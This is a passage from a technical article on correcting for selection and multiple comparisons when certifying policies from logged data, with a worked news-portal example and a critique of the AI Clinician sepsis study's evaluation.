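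With only two tests, accounting for their correlation reduces the required sample only slightly. In *Type I error control and interim monitoring for co-primary hypotheses*, a simulation study for a clinical trial, accounting for a correlation of 0.95 between two test statistics reduced the required sample by 11.1% compared with Bonferroni. At a correlation of 0.71, the reduction was 4.5%. For planning trials with several correlated outcomes, *Methods to adjust for multiple comparisons* recommends plain Bonferroni, which keeps the error rate acceptable up to a correlation of about 0.6.

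A large reduction in the effective number of tests can also save little data. *Establishing an adjusted p-value threshold to control the family-wide type 1 error* adjusts for correlation between genetic variants, which in one population lowers the number of tests to correct for from about 2.4 million to about 164,000. In one of its examples, the number of cases needed for 80% power falls only from 6,160 to 5,270.

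### Large weights and distribution-free bounds

How well the log covers a policy can matter more than how many candidates there are. If the logging system took a policy's favoured action with probability 0.01 instead of 0.10, testing that policy takes about ten times as many records. Going from one candidate to 1,000 multiplies the records needed by only 3.6.

Large weights also worsen the tail error that makes a Bonferroni-corrected normal test too lenient. A policy worth 0.10 whose matching records have weight 100 averages ten rewarded matches in the full log. A normal test corrected for 100 candidates passes the policy if it gets 21 or more rewarded matches. This happens with probability 0.0016 instead of the intended 0.0005, so with 100 independent policies like this one, the risk of at least one false pass is about 15%. A single test on half of the log has an error rate of about 7%,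 much closer to the intended 5%.

A distribution-free bound avoids this error but requires more data. For SNPL, Cho and colleagues use an empirical Bernstein bound, whose margin depends on both the variance and the range of the weighted rewards:

$$\hat\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(3m/2\delta)}{n}}+\frac{3R\,\ln(3m/2\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the weighted rewards and $R$ is the width of their range, which is 10 in the running example. Certifying the policy worth 0.13 with this bound takes about 19,000 records for a single candidate, compared with 6,900 under the normal approximation. With 100 candidates, the bound requires about 40,000 records.

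The margin is already wide for one candidate, so correcting for 100 multiplies the data required by 2.1 instead of 2.8. An equal split now requires as much data as the correction at about 70 candidates, instead of 13. Logarithmic smoothing, with $\lambda$ fixed in advance to suit this gain, requires about 14,000 records for one candidate and 28,000 for 100. Hoeffding's inequality, which ignores the variance, requires about 190,000 for one candidate, or about 17 million if the weights are 100.

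### Choosing the split fraction

Yin and Small choose the fraction by simulation. They take outcomes from untreated people, add invented treatment effects to some of them, and try every fraction from 1% to 99% on many datasets made this way. They accept any fraction that gives at least 95% of the maximum power. The portal's engineers could similarly keep the logged contexts and actions and simulate rewards with a plausible gain for a few of the rules.

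The exact fraction usually matters little. In the example with 100 independent candidates, giving the selection set anywhere from 50% to 70% of the log keeps the chance of success within about 5% of its maximum. Yin and Small also find that power is flat near its peak. They recommend a fraction of about 60% when using Bonferroni. (Their text assigns this 60% to the planning sample, but their algorithm defines the fraction as the share used for the final test.)

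If only one of many dissimilar policies is good, selection needs at least half of the log. When the search is easier, most of the log can be left for the test. In the synthetic tests of SNPL with 2,500 candidates, for example, a policy passed in 51% of simulations when selection used 25% of the data, in 40% when it used 50%, and in 21% when it used 75%. High-confidence policy improvement and CSPI-MT use 20% of the data for selection, which suits these easier searches better than a search for one good policy among 100.

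### Cutting the candidate set beforehand

Shortening the list from 100 candidates to 10 reduces the data needed for a Bonferroni test by about a third, and shortening it from 1,000 to 100 reduces it by about a quarter. This is worthwhile only if good policies are likely to stay on the list. If only one of 100 candidates is good, dropping 90 at random removes it 90% of the time, but doing so does little harm if half of the candidates are good.

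The engineers can also drop candidates that the log can't evaluate well. They can predict each policy's noise from the contexts and the logging probabilities, using the average of

$$\sum_a\frac{\pi(a\mid x)^2}{\mu(a\mid x)},$$

which is the expected squared weight. They should do this before looking at the logged actions and rewards, ideally on contexts from an earlier period. Choosing the policies with the most matching records in the log itself would introduce a bias, because a policy with more matches than expected also tends to have a higher importance-weighted estimate.

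Shortlisting several candidates on part of the log is a compromise between testing only the top one and testing them all. In the example with 100 independent candidates, suppose the team keeps the ten with the highest estimates in a 20% selection set and applies Bonferroni to those ten on the remaining 80%. The best policy makes the shortlist about 52% of the time and, when it does, passes its test 54% of the time, so its overall chance of passing is 28%. This is well above the 12% from testing only the top candidate, but below the 38% from applying Bonferroni on the full log.

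Shortlisting had more power than Bonferroni in the *Planning for gold* (2024) simulations of observational studies, where the test must allow for hidden differences between treated and untreated people. Shortlisting hypotheses on 20% of the data gave a power of about 65%, compared with 58% for Bonferroni without splitting and 28% for a simpler splitting method. The advantage over Bonferroni is modest and comes from a different kind of test, so it is only weak evidence that shortlisting helps when selecting policies.

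### When the log is too small

Before looking at any rewards, the engineers can check whether the log is large enough by dividing the smallest gain worth having by the standard error expected for a single policy on the full log. If the result is below 2.49, no remedy in this comparison can certify that gain with 80% power, because each needs at least as much data as a single test of a policy fixed in advance. A less noisy estimator or a policy closer to the logging policy may help. If neither does, the team needs new data.

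With 10,000 records in the running example, the smallest gain that meets this standard is about 0.025, an improvement in the click rate from 10% to 12.5%. The following numbers of records would be needed to certify a gain of 0.01 for one fixed policy:

| Source of the data | Records |
|---|---|
| The existing logging policy | 62,000 |
| A new logging policy that takes the candidate's action half the time | about 12,000 |
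| A live trial of the candidate | about 5,600 |

In the text-message data that Cho and colleagues used for SNPL, which had about 13,000 records, the estimated distance between a policy's value and its requirement was sometimes as small as 0.008 standard errors. If a true gain were that small, a single test would need about 1.3 billion records to detect it. For actions the system never logged, more data from the same logging policy doesn't help.

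### The remedies compared

The table below shows how much data each remedy needs, as a multiple of the data needed to test one policy fixed in advance, assuming that the normal approximation is adequate. It leaves out bias-corrected point estimates because they don't certify anything, and Berman and colleagues point out that their extra variance can make certification harder.

| Remedy | What it guarantees | What it assumes | What it costs | When to use it |
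|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni on the full log | At most a 5% chance of any false claim | Fixed list, not trained on the log | 1.9, 2.8 and 3.6 for 10, 100 and 1,000 candidates | Unlike candidates written in advance |
| Joint critical value | Same, in large samples | Also jointly normal estimates with accurate correlations | 1.7 for 100 candidates with correlations of 0.9 | Many similar candidates |
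| Fixed-order testing | Same as Bonferroni | Order chosen without the test data | 1 for the first candidate; later ones are tested only if all earlier ones pass | One clear favourite |
| Split with one test | A valid bound for the chosen policy | Independent parts, one use of the test set | 1.25 to 2 for the test; about 4 in total for 100 unlike candidates and an equal split | Policies trained on the log, or a best policy that is easy to recognize |
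| Median over many equal splits | A valid bound if every split has the same target | The same policy wins on every split | About 2.1 for the test | When one split might be unusual |
| Selection by lower bound | A limit on regret, if the margins cover all candidates | Reliable standard errors | Nothing for selection; certification costs extra | Candidates with unequal support in the log |
| Conditional or hybrid interval | A valid interval for the winner | Known selection rule, accurate normal approximation | Close to 1 for a clear winner; much more for the conditional interval near a tie | Reporting the winner's value from a short list; hybrid if a near tie is possible |
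| Union bound over a whole class | Valid bounds for every policy in the class | A finite class, fixed in advance | 9.5 for 10 billion policies | Simple rules trained on the full log |
| Pass-or-fail answers | At most a 5% chance of a false pass | Nothing else leaks, and the team stops at the first pass | Same as Bonferroni over the permitted submissions, on the reserved part | Repeated revision of failed policies |
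| Anytime-valid bound | A bound that holds at every sample size | Known logging probabilities, stable population | About 2 in the running example | A growing log that the team checks often |
| New data | Depends on the test used | Permission to change the logging policy or run a trial | About one eleventh of the records for a live trial in the running example | Gains below 2.5 standard errors, or missing support |

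## Checking a reported improvement

Suppose the portal's engineers tell a reviewer, "Our new policy beats the current one by 12%, with 95% confidence, on logged data." The new policy shows its favourite article half the time and otherwise picks one of the ten at random, as the current policy always does. On the log of 10,000 visits, the estimated gain has a standard error of 0.0047, or 4.7% of the current click rate of 0.10. An ordinary 5% test requires a gain of about 8%, so the claim passes, with a p-value of 0.006. A policy that always showed its favourite would need a gain of about 16%, so the same claim would fail. Whether the reviewer can trust the p-value depends on how the engineers found the policy.

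### Five questions for the team

The reviewer should ask how many candidates, seeds and checkpoints (saved versions of a run) the team tried. "We compared three models" is not enough detail, because if the engineers trained each model from ten random seeds and scored twenty checkpoints of every run, they compared 600 policies. An improvement with a p-value of 0.006 remains significant at the 0.05 level after a Bonferroni correction for eight candidates, but not for nine. The reviewer should also ask for the experiment records, because people tend to forget the runs that failed.

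A reader checking a reported improvement should ask which data influenced the choice of policy. A good answer lists every decision and the records the team consulted for it. "We evaluated on held-out data" is a bad answer if the team also used those data to decide when to stop training. The list should include earlier projects, since a policy that performed best on the same records last year may be the starting point for the current project.

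The reviewer should ask what unit the team used to split the data. Splitting rows at random, 80/20, is a concern whenever visitors return or decisions come in sequences, because the same person can then be in both parts. The team should be able to state how many separate visitors or trajectories the test set contains.

A reviewer can ask for the effective sample size, which can be small even when the log has ten million rows. In the portal's case, the whole claim depends on about 25 more clicks on the articles the rule favours than the 100 expected by chance. Without ten of those clicks, the estimated gain would fall from 12% to 7.5%, and the rule would no longer pass. The reviewer can also ask for this calculation and for the largest weight in the log.

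A reported improvement can be wrong if the baseline comes from a dashboard that covers a different period from the logged data. Suppose the dashboard shows a 10% click rate for the current system, but its rate during the logged period was 10.5%. If the new policy's estimated rate is 11.2%, the gain is 6.7%, not the 12% implied by the dashboard figure. The team should estimate the difference between the two policies on the same records and report an interval for it.

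### Hidden comparisons

A team that tested only one policy may still have analysed it in many ways. Each choice it makes after seeing results is another comparison, even if every option is defensible.

**Caps on large weights.** Suppose a log has 1,000 matching records with weight 10, of which 100 earned a reward, and one record with weight 1,000. If the heavy record has no reward, weighted importance sampling gives 0.091 without a cap and 0.100 with a cap of 10. If it has a reward, the estimates are 0.182 and 0.101. An analyst who sets the cap after seeing the results can report the higher estimate in either case, 0.100 without the reward and 0.182 with it.

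**Reward definitions.** The engineers could count all clicks, or only those followed by the visitor finishing the article. If half of all clicks meet the stricter definition, the two estimated gains have a correlation of about 0.71. Testing both and reporting whichever passes raises the risk of a false claim from 5% to about 8%.

The choice of discount factor can change which of two policies scores higher. Suppose one policy earns a reward of 1 immediately and another earns 2 after fifty steps. The later reward is worth 1.21 with a discount factor of 0.99, so the second policy scores higher, but it is worth only 0.73 with a discount factor of 0.98, which puts the first policy ahead.

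Four caps, three estimators, two reward definitions and two discount factors give 48 ways to analyze each candidate. Most of the results will be highly correlated, so the correction needed is smaller than for 48 unrelated policies. The team can avoid the correction by using older data to choose one analysis before scoring any candidates.

### Choosing the estimator is a selection too

Comparing estimators is often worthwhile because no estimator is always the most accurate, and the best one can change with the policy under evaluation, as Udagawa, Kiyohara and colleagues (2023) point out in *Policy-Adaptive Estimator Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation*. A poor choice can make a bad policy look best. But a team that runs several estimators and reports the highest result adds candidates to the comparison. In the running example, reporting the higher of the plain and weighted importance sampling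 estimates for a single deterministic policy overstates its value by about 0.001 on average. The bias is larger when the estimators disagree more.

Cief and colleagues choose the estimator by its predicted accuracy instead. Their method, off-policy cross-validation, works as follows for one fixed policy:

1. Divide the log at random into two parts, and repeat this ten times.
2. Compute the estimator under consideration on one part and an unbiased estimate, the validator, on the other. The validator is importance weighting or the doubly robust estimator.
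3. Square the difference between the two numbers and average over the ten divisions.
4. Add a penalty for how much the squared differences vary, and pick the estimator with the lowest total.
5. Apply that estimator to the whole log.

(The text describes the penalty as one standard error, but the published pseudocode adds a standard deviation, which is about three times as large for ten divisions.)

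Cief and colleagues tested cross-validation on nine classification datasets turned into logs, where they knew the true values. It avoided choosing the worst of three estimators and was more accurate on average than two earlier selection methods, including one by Udagawa and colleagues. The validator has to be unbiased. When they used model-based evaluation as the validator, the method chose model-based evaluation, even though that estimator performed poorly. For tuning caps and similar settings, values suggested by theory generally did best where they existed, and cross-validation often matched them.

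The method protects against picking an estimator because its answer is pleasing, but not against the winner's curse in choosing the policy. If luck raised the winning rule's estimate from 0.100 to 0.112, the validator also averages about 0.112, and the method uses that as the true value. The method also covers only single decisions and doesn't supply a confidence interval that accounts for the choice of estimator.

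### A log on which no policy can win

The reviewer can test the whole procedure without identifying every hidden comparison. The idea is to run it on data in which the action makes no difference and see how large a gain it reports:

1. Keep the logged contexts and fit a model that predicts the reward from the context alone.
2. For each record, draw a new action from the logging probabilities and a new reward from that model.
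3. Rerun everything the team did, including training, tuning and the choice of estimator, and note the gain it would have claimed.
4. Repeat this a few hundred times. The p-value is one plus the number of reruns that reach the real claim, divided by one plus the number of reruns.

For sequences, the states must not depend on the actions either. The reviewer can keep each recorded sequence of states and its outcome, and redraw only the actions.

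The refugee-matching simulation by Bastani and colleagues met a weaker condition. Locations affected employment, but because every location was full, no assignment could change expected total employment. The simulation reused one trained model of each type for all 250 test groups. An audit should repeat the training as well, because chance variation in the training data is part of what it has to measure.

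Suppose the portal's 12% rule was the best of forty unrelated rules of the same kind. In the simulation, every reward is 1 with probability 0.10, regardless of the article. Across reruns, the winner's gain averages about 10%, and it is 12% or more in roughly a quarter of them. The p-value is therefore about 0.25 instead of 0.006. The winning rule would have needed a gain of about 15% to be significant at the 5% level.

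The test covers only the steps that the reviewer reruns. If the engineers changed the reward definition after looking at a chart, the rerun needs a rule that imitates this decision, or its gains will be too small. Drawing new actions also hides errors in the logging probabilities, because the new actions are drawn from the recorded probabilities. Keeping the logged actions and redrawing only the rewards would expose such errors, but this is valid only if the system didn't adapt to earlier rewards. A low p-value is evidence that actions affect rewards somewhere in the log, but it doesn't remove the upward bias from the reported 12%.

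### The AI Clinician

We can apply these questions to a published claim from a well-known medical study. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) trained policies to choose treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Every four hours, for up to 72 hours, a policy picks one of 25 dose combinations of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The reward is +100 for survival and −100 for death, with a discount factor of 0.99.

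The paper discloses that the researchers built 500 candidate models, each from a random 80% of 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston hospital. They evaluated each model's policy on the remaining 20% by weighted importance sampling with a bootstrap, and chose the policy with the highest 95% lower bound. Because they selected on this bound, it no longer holds at 95% for the chosen policy. If the 20% also differed between models, as the methods section suggests, a model could be chosen because its validation patients did unusually well. The paper notes that the best lower bound exceeded the clinicians' upper bound once enough models had been built, but the best lower bound can only rise or stay the same as models are added.

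The external dataset, which contains 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive care units, avoids this problem because the stated selection rule didn't use it. The chosen policy had a median estimated value of 84.5 there, compared with 56.9 for the clinicians, and choosing among 500 models can't explain that difference.

Testing on new patients doesn't correct a weakness in the estimator, however, and a rough calculation suggests there was one. Hospital mortality in the external data was 16.4%, which gives an average return of 67.2 before discounting. The clinicians' value of 56.9 is 85% of that. With the same discount, a policy that kept every patient alive would score about 85, so an estimate of 84.5 implies almost no deaths. Even if the patients with the most weight in the estimate had stayed for only ten steps, the implied mortality would be below 4%.

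The likely reason is a small effective sample size. Patients received close to the recommended fluid dose about 36% of the time. If that held independently at each of 14 steps, fewer than one patient in a million would match at every step. The patients who match are probably those whose treatment hardly changed, and they get most of the weight in the estimate.

The baseline was uncertain too, because the researchers had to estimate the clinicians' dosing probabilities from the records. They repeated the comparison with 500 estimates of the clinicians' policy while keeping the AI policy fixed. The AI policy's lower bound exceeded the clinicians' upper bound in 66.4% of the 500 comparisons.

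Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) noticed in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the clinicians in most of the 500 models. They argued that importance sampling leaves out difficult patients whom the AI policy would have treated differently, and that four-hour steps are too coarse for drugs that act almost immediately. They also questioned the external data, from which the original study had excluded 331 of 459 units. In their own version of the method, the policy left one patient with low blood pressure untreated for hours.

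The original researchers replied in Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They agreed that the no-drug estimate counts only the healthiest patients, but denied that this affects the AI policy, which gives more vasopressors than clinicians do. They had excluded units with unreliable treatment records. They also argued that the critics' results can't show whether the original ones are reproducible, because the critics had used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both drugs.

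The reply is convincing about the attempted reproduction and the single patient, but weaker on the no-drug policy. The AI policy may prescribe more drugs, but the patients who match its recommendations could still be atypical, and the near-zero implied mortality suggests that they are. The no-drug policy was an accidental check on the evaluation, because it beat the clinicians when few doctors would expect it to.

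The university's announcement, Wighton's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, reported that the technology "was found to predict the best treatment strategy". The researchers' own reply more cautiously describes the system as "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device. Later work hasn't settled the matter. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) reports that the modelling procedure gives consistent results in two versions of the Boston database, but a bias shared by both versions would also produce consistent results. Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, still describe evaluation as a severe challenge for the field.

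### What a report should disclose

With the following information, a reviewer can check most claims without rerunning the code:

- every policy scored, including seeds, checkpoints and abandoned versions, and the rule that picked the winner
- the records used for each decision, the unit of splitting, and any earlier use of the test set
- the estimator, caps, reward definition and discount factor, when the team fixed them, and the results of any alternatives it tried
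- whether the system recorded the logging probabilities or the team estimated them
- the effective sample size, the largest weight, and how the result changes without the ten most influential records
- the source of the baseline and an interval for the difference between the two policies
- the correction for selection, and the gains that the same procedure reports on data without an effect

An honest version of the portal's claim would read: "The best of forty rules had an estimated gain of 12% on the log we used to choose it. The 95% lower bound on its gain, corrected for all forty rules, is about −2%. If no rule were better than another, the same search would still produce an estimated gain of at least 12% in a quarter of logs."
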